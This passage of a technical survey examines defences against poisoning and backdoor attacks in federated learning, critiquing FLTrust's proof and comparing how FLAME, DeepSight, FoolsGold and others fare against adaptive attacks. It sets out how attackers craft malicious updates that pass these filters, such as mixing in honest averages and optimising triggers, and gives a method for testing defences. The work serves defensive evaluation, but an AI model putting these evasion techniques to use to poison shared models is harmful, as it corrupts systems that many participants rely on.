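Cao and colleagues also prove a theorem for "an arbitrary number of malicious clients". It assumes that the loss (the quantity that training minimises) is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some μ > 0, and that its curvature is at most L. It also assumes that each round has one training step and that the root dataset and all clients' data come from the same distribution. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and federated clients rarely have identically distributed data. *Bant* (2025) criticises the assumption of identically distributed data as inconsistent with the purpose of federated learning.

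Let w* be the best possible model and wᵗ the global model after t rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the theorem states that

‖wᵗ − w*‖ ≤ (1 − ρ)ᵗ ‖w⁰ − w*‖ + 12αE/ρ

where

E = σ · √( 2(d · ln 6 + ln(3/δ)) / |D₀| )

Here d is the number of model parameters, |D₀| is the number of root examples, and σ describes how much the gradient (the direction and size of the correction) varies between examples. The error term E grows with the square root of d/|D₀|, so 100 examples give a weak guarantee for any sizeable model. E is about 11σ even for the smallest model in the experiments, which has 3,372 parameters and is used for the phone sensor data, and about 98σ for the CIFAR-10 network.

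A more serious problem is the factor 1 − ρ, which has to be below 1 for the first term to shrink. The theorem defines it as

1 − ρ = √(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + 24αE₂ + 2αL

where E₂ is another positive error term. The proof sets α to μ/(2L²), which makes the last term μ/L. Since μ can't exceed L, the first and last terms alone always add up to more than 1. With μ/L = 0.1, for instance, they add up to about 1.10. The bound then gets looser every round, and the condition for the limit stated in the theorem never holds. Redoing the calculation with a different α doesn't help.

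The claim that covers any number of malicious clients has a counterexample, so a tighter proof could not prove it. Suppose the loss is a perfectly round bowl with μ = L = 1, the server's update points exactly at the best model, and every client is malicious. The clients all send the same update, at just under a right angle to the server's. Their scores are tiny, but dividing by the total score makes their weights sum to one, and rescaling makes each update as long as the server's. The model therefore moves almost sideways, and with the proof's α of 0.5 it gets about 12% further from the best model each round.

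The proof also doesn't use the honest clients' updates, so it can't show how much they help. The case for FLTrust rests on experiments.

### Poisoned, synthetic and missing root data

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if the root dataset is poisoned, for example by an insider or because it came from the internet. Poisoned root data can even make FLTrust score a malicious client above an honest one. If 20% of the root images in the perpendicular example above carried the trigger, the server's update would have the same mix as the malicious client's, so the malicious client would score 1 and an honest client 0.97. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026), which also relies on root data, suggests using existing data-cleaning methods to make the data more reliable.

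Other researchers try to reduce the amount of real data that the server needs:

- *GuardFed* (2025) starts from a few real records and generates synthetic ones that preserve the distribution of each feature and the correlations between features.
- *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) needs no real records. The server saves the global models from the early rounds and builds a synthetic dataset on which training should give results like those from the clients' real data. Attackers who take part in those rounds could influence the dataset, however.
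- *Federated Learning Client Pruning for Noisy Labels* (2024) replaced real validation images with ones from an image generator, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. This filter removes clients with accidental labelling errors, so the result may not carry over to attackers.
- *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) tests server data with realistic flaws. For handwritten characters, the server has synthetic examples that show each letter in only one case, while many of the clients' classes mix upper and lower case.

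Tripathi and colleagues argue that a server working with many user devices often has no labelled data for a root dataset, and that collecting some would undermine the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. An outside auditor could instead hold the root data and check the updates. *FL-OA* (2026) builds on this idea but points out that the auditor's data may still differ from the clients' data, the same mismatch that made FLTrust fail with biased root data.

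## Testing a filter against an attacker who knows it

The designers of FoolsGold, FLAME, DeepSight, shadow learning and FLTrust all tested their own defences, in part against attackers who knew the rule. Designers have little reason to search hard for an attack that defeats their own work, and when Cao and colleagues searched for one against FLTrust, they found nothing stronger than the attack they started with. Other researchers have since published attacks that get past FLAME, DeepSight, FoolsGold and FLTrust. How much each result proves depends on what the attacker knew, how many clients it controlled and whether the testers ran the whole defence. Papers also use "adaptive" loosely, and *Integrating Identity-Based Identification against Adaptive Adversaries in Federated Learning* (2025) points out that the field has no settled definition of an adaptive adversary.

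### From acceptance rule to attack

An attacker who knows the filter has an optimisation problem to solve:

maximise harm(Δ), subject to: the server accepts Δ

*Stealth by Conformity* (2025) compares evading a filter with making adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, within a fixed bound, to fool a trained model. Here the attacker alters the update instead of the input, and the bound is the range that the server tolerates. The idea is nearly as old as the defences. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) added terms to the attacker's training objective for the two things a server might check, accuracy on validation data and the statistics of the weight changes. The resulting updates looked much like honest ones and still planted the attacker's error in the model.

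A tester can proceed as follows:

1. Run the complete defence against an ordinary attack and check that the result matches the published one. Otherwise a later failure may only show that the code is wrong.
2. Write the acceptance rule as a constraint on one client's update, given everyone else's. For FoolsGold and FLTrust, which mostly reduce weights, multiply the harm by the weight the update would get.
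3. Search for the most harmful update that satisfies the constraint, and measure how far it moves the average.
4. Repeat the search with more malicious clients, with less knowledge and over more rounds.
5. Run the same attack without a defence, and try the same trigger on a model trained without an attacker.

Whether a defense passes a test can depend on the number of malicious clients and the number of rounds. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, attacked Bulyan, a robust averaging rule that selects updates much as Krum does and then requires a majority to agree on each coordinate. The server assumed at most four malicious clients among 20. On CIFAR-10, two attackers had a success rate of 10.4% after 100 rounds. Four attackers reached 37.2% after 50 rounds and 61.2% after 100. Bulyan would have passed if tested against only two attackers,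 and stopping the four-attacker test at 50 rounds would have understated the attack's success.

### What each rule leaves free

| Defence | What the server measures | What an accepted update can still contain |
|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | similarity between clients | a direction that no other client shares, at any length unless the server clips |
| FLAME | distance to the majority group | a malicious part about as long as an honest client's own deviation |
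| DeepSight | variety of training labels, inferred from the output layer and predictions | changes in earlier layers, or a backdoor with many target labels |
| Spectral filtering | shift in representations | a trigger whose representation resembles that of the target class |
| FLTrust | angle to the server's update | any part perpendicular to the server's update, at a reduced weight |

The entry for FLAME follows from a short calculation. Suppose each honest update consists of a part μ of length 1 that all honest clients share and a personal part of length s. In a large model, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so treat the personal parts as perpendicular to μ and to each other. The squared distance between two honest updates is then

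s² + s² = 2s²

Suppose each honest update is a shared vector μ plus noise of length s, perpendicular to μ and to every other client's noise. An attacker sends μ plus a malicious part of length b, perpendicular to μ and to all the noise. The squared distance between two honest updates is 2s², and the squared distance from the attacker's update to any honest one is s² + b². If b is less than s, the attacker's update is closer to every honest update than the honest updates are to each other, so FLAME links it into the majority group early. The same condition holds for cosine distance. The attacker's update is also shorter than an honest one, so clipping to the median length doesn't shrink it any more than an honest update.

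The filter compares individual updates, but the damage depends on their average. Suppose ten of 100 clients are malicious, s = 3, b is just under 3, and the server accepts every update. In the average, the shared part has length 1, with 0.9 from the honest clients and 0.1 from the attackers. The 90 honest clients' personal parts mostly cancel, leaving a remainder of length about 0.28 that points in a new direction each round. The ten malicious parts all point the same way and add up to almost 0.3. An attack can therefore pass as ordinary variation in each update and still be as strong in the average as all the honest variation combined.

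The attacker needs to know μ for this. If it can't see other clients' updates, it can train k of its own clients on clean data and average the results, which leaves an error of length s/√k. The condition becomes

b < s · √(1 − 1/k)

An attacker with a single client has no room, but with two clients it keeps 71% of the room, and with ten it keeps 95%. The model gives every honest client the same amount of scatter, and real updates are messier than that, but it suggests that an attacker with a handful of clients gains little from spying on the other clients.

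### Two attacks on FLAME

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, built an attack on this principle. They mix each poisoned update with an average of honest ones and search for the smallest share of the honest average that lets the update pass. To pass, the mixed update must be no further in angle from any honest update than the honest updates are from each other. They ran the attack with and without knowledge of FLAME's rule, and with and without access to the honest updates. When the attacker didn't know the rule, it used ordinary distance instead of angle. The table gives the attack success rate under FLAME on CIFAR-10.

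| Malicious share | Ordinary distributed backdoor | Rule and updates known | Only updates known | Only rule known | Neither known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 65% | 60% | 53% | 48% |
| 5% | 13% | 75% | 74% | 74% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 79% | 78% | 79% | 54% |
| 20% | 27% | 79% | 79% | 80% | 63% |

On CIFAR-10, an attacker who knew the rule gained 12 percentage points from also seeing the honest updates when 2% of clients were malicious, and almost nothing when 5% or more were. On Fashion-MNIST and on handwritten characters sorted by writer, the gain was never more than seven points. Knowing the rule helped an attacker who couldn't see the updates more, by up to 25 points on CIFAR-10. But even an attacker who knew neither the rule nor the updates reached between 43% and 51% on the three datasets with 2% of the clients. Main-task accuracy stayed within four points of its level without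 an attack.

The version of FLAME that Yang and colleagues describe in this test clips updates before clustering them and adds no noise. Clipping first does not change the angles between updates, but leaving out the noise is a problem. FLAME's designers identified the same omission as one of the faults in an earlier claim to have bypassed FLAME. It is hard to know how much the noise would have changed the results.

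*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes all three of FLAME's steps and presents an attack designed to survive the noise FLAME adds. The attacker knows the rule, its settings and every honest update before sending its own. It trains its model to stay close in angle to the clients that FLAME keeps while using the full length that clipping allows. With 20 clients holding similar CIFAR-10 data, the attack's success rate was 55.6% with two attackers and 98.3% with eight. The paper counts a defense as broken at a 50% success rate, and one attacker was enough to break Krum but not FLAME.

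FLAME resisted the attack better in some of their other tests. On MNIST, the attack needed eight malicious clients. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that a small network on an easy task leaves less room to hide a backdoor. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data, the attack needed four malicious clients instead of two. The calculation above predicts the opposite, since honest clients' updates should scatter more when their data differ. Yang and colleagues did find higher success rates on the handwritten characters, where clients' data differ, but the dataset changed along with the unevenness, so whether uneven data help an attacker against FLAME remains unsettled.

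Fenaux and colleagues also call the combination of FoolsGold and Krum "broken by construction", without running it. They argue that one client can defeat Krum and that FoolsGold doesn't help against a single attacker. This argument doesn't fit the version Fung and colleagues tested. Krum adopts one update, so an attacker that gets chosen controls the whole round. Fung and colleagues used Multi-Krum, which removes one client and keeps the rest, so an accepted attacker's update would still be averaged with many honest ones. The combination has other weaknesses, as Examples A and B showed, but whether a single attacker can defeat it would have to be measured.

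### Two attacks on DeepSight

DeepSight looks for clients whose training labels lack variety. F3BA, an attack by Fang and Chen, is designed to leave as few traces as possible in the model. It flips the signs of a small fraction of the weights, those least important to the main task, so that the trigger strongly activates each layer. It then briefly trains the model to associate that activation with the target label. It also adapts the trigger to the model instead of using a fixed pattern.

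With four malicious clients among 20 and data spread unevenly across clients, DeepSight did not stop F3BA on CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet. On Tiny ImageNet, it did stop two older attacks: a distributed backdoor and Neurotoxin, which hides a backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change. Fang and Chen attribute the failure against F3BA to DeepSight's clustering, which they found unstable when clients' data differ, so that DeepSight "reduces to plain" averaging.

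That explanation doesn't quite match their figures. Without any attack, DeepSight lowered accuracy from 71.7% to 64.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.8% to 31.1% on Tiny ImageNet, so it was removing or shrinking something. Their description of DeepSight also differs from the original. In their version, the server judges the variety of labels from predictions on random inputs and clusters with DBSCAN, whereas the original counts changed neurons in the output layer and uses the newer HDBSCAN. Rieger and colleagues had found that DeepSight nearly matched plain averaging when no one attacked. The result is a reason for caution about DeepSight on uneven data, but it may partly be due to differences between the filter tested and the original.

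*Venomancer* more directly violates DeepSight's assumption that malicious clients' data cover few labels. A small generator network learns to produce a barely visible pattern for any image and any label, so the attacker can choose the target label when using the backdoor. The poisoned data therefore cover many labels, which plausibly explains the attack's success against DeepSight, though *Venomancer* doesn't give this explanation. After 1,000 rounds on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 92.5% under DeepSight and 88.1% under plain averaging. Main-task accuracy was 60.7% and 68.5% respectively, so DeepSight reduced accuracy without protecting against the attack.

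Of the eight defences in that comparison, only clipping with added noise stopped the attack, but it also reduced main-task accuracy to 10.3%, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

The malicious share of a round can be much higher than the malicious share of all clients. *Venomancer* claims that its attack works when 2% of all clients are malicious, and the DeepSight test had four malicious clients in a pool of 200. But those four took part in every round of 20 clients, so 20% of the clients in each round were malicious. If the server had drawn its clients at random, a round would have included 0.4 malicious clients on average. Fang and Chen consider guaranteed participation unrealistic and drew their clients at random.

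### Triggers the model already responds to

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SPA*, tested an attacker with far fewer advantages. It controlled one client in 100, knew nothing about the defence and saw no other client's data. The server drew ten clients per round, and the attack lasted 100 of 2,100 rounds, so the attacker took part about ten times. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10. The first attack in the table trains on a fixed trigger in the ordinary way, while A3FL optimises the trigger so that the backdoor survives attempts to unlearn it.

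| Defence | Fixed trigger | A3FL | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| DeepSight | 65.4% | 96.7% | 99.9% |
| FoolsGold | 61.5% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| RFLBAT | 83.4% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| FLAME | 0.3% | 98.6% | 99.9% |

SPA trains the model to give triggered images nearly the same representations as ordinary images of the target class, rather than to connect the trigger with a label, so the backdoor causes little of the shift that a spectral filter detects. RFLBAT, which applies principal component analysis to the updates and then groups them, was the defence most like a spectral filter in the comparison, and it failed against all three attacks. The comparison did not include shadow learning, but its designers tested it against an attacker who aligned representations in a similar way, and the attack had little success.

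FoolsGold's failure was to be expected, since it looks for clients whose updates resemble each other and there was only one attacker. DeepSight barely affected even the ordinary attack, although the DeepSight paper reported attack success rates near zero. Each round had only ten clients, at most one of them malicious, which gave DeepSight's clustering little data for separating malicious updates from benign ones.

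FLAME's results show the clearest pattern. Zhu and colleagues tested it against six attacks. On CIFAR-10, FLAME kept the success rate of all four fixed-trigger attacks below 0.3%, but the two attacks that optimise the trigger both exceeded 98%. The difference was almost as clear on the other two datasets, where no fixed-trigger attack exceeded 6%.

These results could mean that SPA and A3FL hide their updates better, or that they hardly need to hide them. Zhu and colleagues look for a pattern that already pushes the global model towards the target label, which they call a "natural backdoor". If such a pattern makes an unpoisoned model assign the target label to 60% of images, an attack success rate of 60% doesn't show whether the filter works, because no filter could have lowered it. The published rates don't subtract this baseline, so a tester should try the finished trigger on a clean model.

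SPA's own breakdown suggests that much of its success comes from the trigger. Without a defence, SPA with an unoptimised trigger had a success rate of 68.1%, about the same as the ordinary attack. Optimising the trigger raised it to 94.4%, and a further constraint on the trigger raised it to 99.9%. Fang and Chen found something similar for F3BA on CIFAR-10 when they attacked CRFL, which relies on clipping and noise. After 100 rounds, flipping signs added about one percentage point to ordinary poisoning, and optimising the trigger added 13 more. F3BA, A3FL, SPA and *Venomancer* all need this check. The attacks by Yang and colleagues and by Fenaux and colleagues optimise the update but not the trigger, so their results are better evidence about FLAME's filter.

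Zhu and colleagues also had three attackers aim for three different labels. Under FLAME, Neurotoxin was harmless with one attacker, at 0.2%, but with three, one attacker reached 95.2% while another stayed at 1.2%. Averaging over the attackers would have hidden this, so a tester should report the most successful attacker's result.

### Does a less visible update do less harm?

Defenders count on a trade-off. An attacker that wants to look honest has to add a second goal to its training, and the two goals compete:

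loss = α · (main task and backdoor) + (1 − α) · (resemblance to honest updates)

*Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* calls this the "adversarial dilemma" and defines a good defence as one that prevents the attacker from fully achieving both goals. MESAS, the defence it proposes, therefore checks many measurements at once, and each one adds another requirement to the second term.

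Fenaux and colleagues express the trade-off as a distance δ between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Filters and robust averaging catch attacks with a large δ. Attacks with a small δ get through, but they plant a weak backdoor that the server can remove by fine-tuning the finished model on clean data. An attack succeeds only if its δ is too small for the filter to catch and too large for fine-tuning to remove the backdoor. To close any gap between the two defenses, they combined FLAME with fine-tuning on 2,000 clean images, 4% of the training data. With eight attackers among 20 clients, the attack success rate fell from 98.3% to 13.7% and main-task accuracy from 80.1% to 74.9%.

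This is the most encouraging result for FLAME in any of these papers, though the attack did not anticipate the fine-tuning. Fenaux and colleagues argue that it didn't need to, because the best attack on the filter is also the best attack on FLAME combined with fine-tuning. That would follow if only δ mattered, but two updates with the same δ can point in different directions, and one may survive fine-tuning better than the other. A harder test would use an attacker who searches for a direction that survives. Unlike FLAME alone, the combination also requires the server to hold clean data, twenty times as much as FLTrust's usual root dataset.

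The trade-off also applies to one round at a time, and training lasts for many. Suppose the accepted malicious updates push the model by a distance a per round in a fixed direction, and honest training undoes a share r of the accumulated displacement x:

x_new = (1 − r) · x + a

If an attacker pushes the model a distance a in the same direction every round and honest clients undo a fraction r of the displacement each round, the displacement levels off at a/r. When a is one hundredth of a normal update and r is 1%, it levels off at the length of one normal update. If honest clients undo nothing, it reaches ten normal updates after 1,000 rounds, compared with about a third of one (√1000 · a) if the push took a random direction each round. For a backdoor, r may be close to zero because honest data contain no triggers, which is a possible explanation for the backdoor leakage that Wang and colleagues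 observed.

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* found that older untargeted attacks lose effect because their malicious updates cancel out across rounds. It measured how often a malicious update to a parameter changed sign from the previous round, using MNIST with the trimmed mean as the defence. For one strong attack, the share was around 10% in the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. The share later rose above 40%, and the model recovered as the updates cancelled out.

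PoisonedFL picks a random direction at the start, keeps to it, and adjusts the size of its updates to what the server seems to accept. The evaluation covered five datasets, with plain averaging and eight defences, including FLAME and FLTrust. There was one fake client for every five honest ones, a malicious share of 17%. Across the 45 combinations of dataset and aggregation method, the error rate rose by between 15.8 and 90.7 percentage points, so neither FLAME nor FLTrust stopped the attack on any dataset. In 29 combinations, the model ended up close to guessing or worse. Two of PoisonedFL's three authors had helped to design FLTrust, so the test of FLTrust was not fully independent, but it also did not come from rivals with an interest in making FLTrust look weak.

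A server could look for clients whose updates point in the same direction round after round. The paper builds such a detector and then evades it by reversing a small, random part of the direction in each round, which weakens the attack only slightly.

The trade-off holds within a round but is much weaker over a whole training run. FLAME and FLTrust evaluate each round independently, so a patient attacker can keep repeating its attack. FoolsGold and FedMAST keep a record of each client, but that doesn't help against clients that keep re-registering.

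### Is the attacker's knowledge realistic?

According to *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), a malicious client normally receives the global model but not the other clients' data or updates, and it takes part only now and then. The attacker of Fenaux and colleagues is unrealistic by this standard, as they acknowledge. They follow the custom in cryptography of assuming an almost all-knowing attacker, because a design that withstands one also withstands weaker attackers. However, a filter that fails against such an attacker may still hold against one who sees less, and the change from two malicious clients to four or eight in their own tests shows how much the setting can matter.

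However, the other attacks make relying on secrecy risky. Yang and colleagues' attack worked almost as well when the attackers estimated honest updates from their own clean data, and PoisonedFL requires neither honest data nor knowledge of the defence.

Attackers can also use the global model, which the server has to send out, to learn whether the filter accepted their updates. PoisonedFL counts how many parameters have moved in its chosen direction over recent rounds. If the server had rejected its updates, about half the parameters would match by chance. In a model with 100,000 parameters, a 51% match would be more than six standard deviations above chance, so the attacker can tell from a small effect that its updates are getting through. When the test finds no effect, the attack shrinks its updates. Zhu and colleagues describe 3DFed, an earlier backdoor attack, as planting an indicator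 in its updates for the same purpose and having a separate module for each of three types of defence. A tester should therefore let the attacker see every global model and respond to it.

The number of malicious clients is often the least certain assumption. PoisonedFL argues that an attacker can simulate phones on a laptop. In its default setting, the attacker needs 240 fake clients alongside 1,200 honest ones. In a group of hospitals, one compromised member is more realistic, as in the tests of SPA.

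Designers of defences have contested some of these attacks. FLAME's designers contested 3DFed, and FedMAST caught all of 3DFed's malicious updates in its own tests. Fenaux and colleagues predict that an attack like theirs would also defeat MESAS, but MESAS's code is not public, and they did not test this prediction.

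## What tests on the same attacks show

Attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare because each team chooses its own attack, dataset and number of clients. Running several filters under the same conditions is fairer. Nguyen and colleagues did this when they introduced FLAME, using the constrain-and-scale attack on three datasets. Each table cell gives the attack success rate followed by main-task accuracy.

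| Defence | Reddit | CIFAR-10 | Device traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 22.6% | 81.9% / 89.8% | 100% / 100% |
| Krum | 100% / 9.6% | 100% / 56.7% | 100% / 84.0% |
| FoolsGold | 0% / 22.5% | 100% / 52.3% | 100% / 99.2% |
| Adaptive Federated Averaging | 100% / 22.4% | 0% / 91.7% | 100% / 87.4% |
| Clipping and noise | 14.0% / 18.9% | 0% / 78.9% | 14.8% / 82.3% |
| Median | 0% / 22.0% | 0% / 50.1% | 0% / 87.7% |
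| FLAME | 0% / 22.3% | 0% / 91.9% | 0% / 99.8% |

FoolsGold stopped the attack on Reddit but made it more successful on CIFAR-10. Every client it rejected on Reddit was malicious, while every client it rejected on CIFAR-10 was honest. The likely reason is that honest clients were more alike on CIFAR-10. Each Reddit client held one author's posts, so honest updates differed and the attackers stood out by resembling each other. Each CIFAR-10 client received random images, so honest updates were similar too, as in Example B. Adaptive Federated Averaging, an older filter that rejects updates whose similarity to the average differs too much from that of the others, worked only on CIFAR-10.

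FoolsGold needs honest updates to be less alike than the attackers' updates. Non-IID data should meet this need, but the label doesn't guarantee it. Nguyen and colleagues describe the device traffic dataset as non-IID, although they split the traffic of one type of device among the clients, and one stretch of a camera's traffic probably looks much like another.

The median also reduced attack success to 0% on all three datasets. Accuracy was higher with FLAME than with the median, by 41.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but only 0.3 on Reddit. Nguyen and colleagues reimplemented the other defences, and their comparison includes neither DeepSight nor FLTrust.

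### Even and uneven data

In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) independently tested 17 defences against 15 attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with every client taking part in every round. They split the data among clients either evenly or unevenly, using a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 for the uneven split. Seven of the attacks were backdoors or label flipping.

The results on MNIST fit the explanation based on similarity. When clients trained for several steps per round on even data, the average attack success rate was 76.0% against FoolsGold, 23.5% against DeepSight and 6.3% against FLAME. On uneven data, the rate fell to 35.5% against FoolsGold but rose to 54.0% against DeepSight and 40.3% against FLAME, which therefore did slightly worse than FoolsGold.

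FoolsGold's lower rate is weaker evidence of protection than it seems, because its main-task accuracy was 42.6% on even data and 24.8% on uneven data, and a model that recognises digits poorly may also be bad at learning a backdoor. FLAME and DeepSight stayed above 96% in both cases. FoolsGold lost more accuracy on uneven data, the kind it was designed for, so similarity between honest clients doesn't explain the loss.

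The comparison also includes DnC, a spectral filter that works on updates. It samples some of their coordinates, finds the direction in which the updates vary most, and removes the updates furthest along that direction. On MNIST, FLTrust had the lowest average attack success rate of all the defences, at 18.8%, compared with 53.2% for DnC. On CIFAR-10, DnC's rate was lower, at 17.6% compared with 46.3% for FLTrust. FoolsGold and DeepSight failed to run in the backdoor tests on CIFAR-10, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to settings that don't adapt to the task.

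Against untargeted attacks, FLTrust did best on both datasets. Its average accuracy was 92.0% on MNIST and 72.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.6% and 67.4% for FLAME. FLTrust's root data came from the same distribution as the clients' data, which is the most favourable case. On uneven MNIST data with one training step per round, DeepSight's accuracy was 35.8%, below the 47.0% of plain averaging.

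Averages over seven attacks can hide how often the worst one succeeds. On CIFAR-10, averaged across the defences, label flipping succeeded 9.1% of the time, while a plain fixed trigger succeeded 74.2% of the time.

### BackFed

Dao and colleagues built BackFed because published tests differ in so many settings. In some tests, the attacker poisons a single round, while in others it poisons one round in every few or attacks continuously. BackFed's main tests use one schedule, in which the server picks clients at random and a malicious client attacks whenever it is picked.

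The CIFAR-10 tests had 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and the server drew ten clients per round. The data were split unevenly among clients, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The model first trained for 2,000 rounds without an attack or a defence, reaching 74.0% accuracy, and then for 300 more with both. Attackers poisoned 20 of every 64 training images, and each attacker held different data. Dao and colleagues did not test FLTrust because they assume that the server has no clean data.

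The table gives the attack success rate averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. Like A3FL, IBA optimises its trigger, which IBA does by training a network to generate it. Multi-Krum had an unrealistic advantage because Dao and colleagues gave it the number of attackers in each round.

| Defence | Fixed trigger | Distributed | Edge-case | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 37.8% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 100% |
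| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 22.6% | 14.5% | 100% | 100% |
| FLAME | 84.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% | 99.6% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 68.2% | 24.3% | 49.7% | 96.9% | 100% |
| RFLBAT | 39.0% | 16.7% | 46.9% | 93.8% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2% | 3.4% | 35.4% | 60.5% | 100% |

FLAME and DeepSight both did worse than using no defence when the attacker used a fixed trigger, the simplest attack in this comparison. In their designers' tests on CIFAR-10, each had reduced attack success to 0%.

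The detection figures suggest why. Against the fixed trigger, FLAME caught 11.5% of the malicious clients, and only 4.1% of the clients it rejected were malicious. When the server draws ten of 100 clients at random and ten of the 100 are malicious, rounds with at least one attacker have about 1.5 on average, so FLAME must have rejected an average of about 4.2 clients in those rounds. Rejecting that many at random would have caught 42% of the attackers. FLAME did much worse than chance, so the malicious updates must have been closer to the main group than many honest ones.

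The same calculation gives the malicious share that remained after each filter had done its work:

| Defence | Attackers caught | Share of rejected clients that were malicious | Estimated malicious share after filtering | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.0% | 3% | 12.2% |
| RFLBAT | 36.2% | 26.3% | 12% | 39.0% |
| None | – | – | 15% | 58.2% |
| DeepSight | 10.4% | 6.7% | 17% | 68.2% |
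| FLAME | 11.5% | 4.1% | 23% | 84.2% |

Attack success rises with the estimated share, so FLAME and DeepSight seem to have helped the attacker by removing honest clients. The estimate is rough because it treats the published percentages as totals over all the rounds with attackers. Both defences also clip updates, and FLAME adds noise, but neither clipping nor noise made up for the filter's errors.

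The ranking is different on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters in which each client is one writer. The server drew 30 of 3,550 clients per round. DeepSight caught 93.7% of the attackers that used a fixed trigger, FLAME caught 69.4%, and Multi-Krum caught 26.3%. FEMNIST has 62 classes instead of ten and three times as many clients per round. Both should help a filter that counts labels and groups clients. Dao and colleagues don't report attack success for these three filters on FEMNIST, so it is unclear how much protection the better detection gave.

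With FoolsGold, the fixed trigger succeeded 98.3% of the time, compared with 65.2% without a defence. Every honest client was a different writer, but the attackers also held different data, so they were not the clones that FoolsGold is meant to detect. Each client also took part in only about one round in 118, which left FoolsGold almost no history to compare.

Dao and colleagues measured main-task accuracy in separate runs without an attack, training a model from scratch under each defence. On FEMNIST, accuracy was 74.8% with plain averaging, 73.7% with DeepSight, 72.6% with FLAME and 10.2% with FoolsGold. But in its designers' own tests, FoolsGold reached 92% on MNIST without an attack. Two independent benchmarks have found that FoolsGold badly damages the model, but neither establishes whether FoolsGold's rule or its implementation is at fault.

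### Errors in the attack code

Some disagreements between papers come from coding errors. Dao and colleagues found that most of the attack code they examined adds the trigger after normalising the image, whereas a real attacker has to add it before. When they corrected a related error in the official code for A3FL, the attack became much weaker. The code for 3DFed miscalculates the distances that DeepSight uses for clustering, which makes DeepSight look worse at detecting malicious updates than it is.

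Dao and colleagues also found the distributed backdoor less effective than an ordinary fixed trigger of the same size, which contradicts the paper that introduced the attack. In that paper, all the attackers took part in the same rounds, so the pieces of the trigger arrived together. When Dao and colleagues reproduced this condition, the attack became stronger and lasted longer.

Dao and colleagues acknowledge that BackFed may contain errors of its own. They mention FLAME's clustering in particular, because it is sensitive to settings such as the minimum cluster size.

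### Ten clients per round or a hundred

The number of clients per round may explain much of the gap between BackFed's results and those in the original papers. With ten clients and one or two attackers, a clustering algorithm has very few updates to group.

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* tested FLAME, DeepSight and FLTrust under the opposite condition. All 100 clients took part in every round, 30 of them were malicious, and the attack never paused. The comparison counts a client as rejected by FLTrust if its update doesn't agree with the server's. The paper seems to have swapped the labels of its two error rates, because its accuracy figures add up only if the "false positive rate" is the share of attackers that a filter missed. Read that way, the results for the distributed backdoor on CIFAR-10 are:

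| Filter | Attackers missed | Honest clients rejected | Honest clients rejected with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 7% | 23% | 43% |
| DeepSight | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| FLTrust | 21% | 20% | 18% |

DeepSight caught every attacker here, but in BackFed it caught 16.6% of those using a distributed backdoor. The two tests also differed in the share of malicious clients and in how the data was divided, so the number of clients may not be the only cause of the gap.

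FLAME rejected about 43 clients without an attack and about 44 with one, of whom 28 were attackers. This is expected from its clustering rule. BackFed reported a similar result on FEMNIST, where FLAME rejected 39.3% of clients in rounds without attackers. DeepSight rejected 25.6% of clients in BackFed's rounds without attackers, but none in the test with 100 clients.

The paper promotes a rival filter, SafeFL, and one of its authors helped to design FLTrust. Neither connection would obviously favour DeepSight.

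### Other choices that change the ranking

The share of malicious clients affects each filter differently. Zhang and colleagues varied it from 10% to 48% on MNIST. Under untargeted attacks, accuracy fell by about 1% with FLTrust and DnC and by about 20% with FLAME. Under backdoors and label flipping, FLAME held up best of the four defences tested, and FLTrust and DnC deteriorated most. In *XFED*, FoolsGold did badly with few attackers, improved as their number grew, then got worse again. A test at only one share could therefore place FoolsGold near the top or near the bottom.

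The attacker's schedule can reverse a ranking of defenses. Besides its main tests, BackFed includes an attack in which all the malicious clients scale up their updates and send them in one round. The table compares this attack with the repeated one, both using a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Repeated attack | One scaled attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |
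| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Clipping | 48.9% | 0% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 100% |

Krum was the best of these defences against the repeated attack but did far worse than clipping or the trimmed mean against the scaled one. Dao and colleagues explain that the scaled updates lie far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum tends to choose one of them. FoolsGold ignores the length of updates, so its failure against the scaled attack confirms that it also needs clipping.

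Tests that start the attack late, as BackFed's do, miss some of the accuracy lost to filtering. FLAME's test on uneven data has the same weakness. Dao and colleagues avoid it by measuring accuracy in separate runs trained from scratch. Tests that stop early miss slow attacks. In Wang and colleagues' 12,000-round runs, described in the section on spectral filtering, backdoors eventually got past every existing defence tested.

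Tests with some triggers can't distinguish between filters. IBA succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 under every filter in the BackFed table. Dao and colleagues also found that an optimised trigger can have a success rate of up to 60% before the attacker has poisoned anything.

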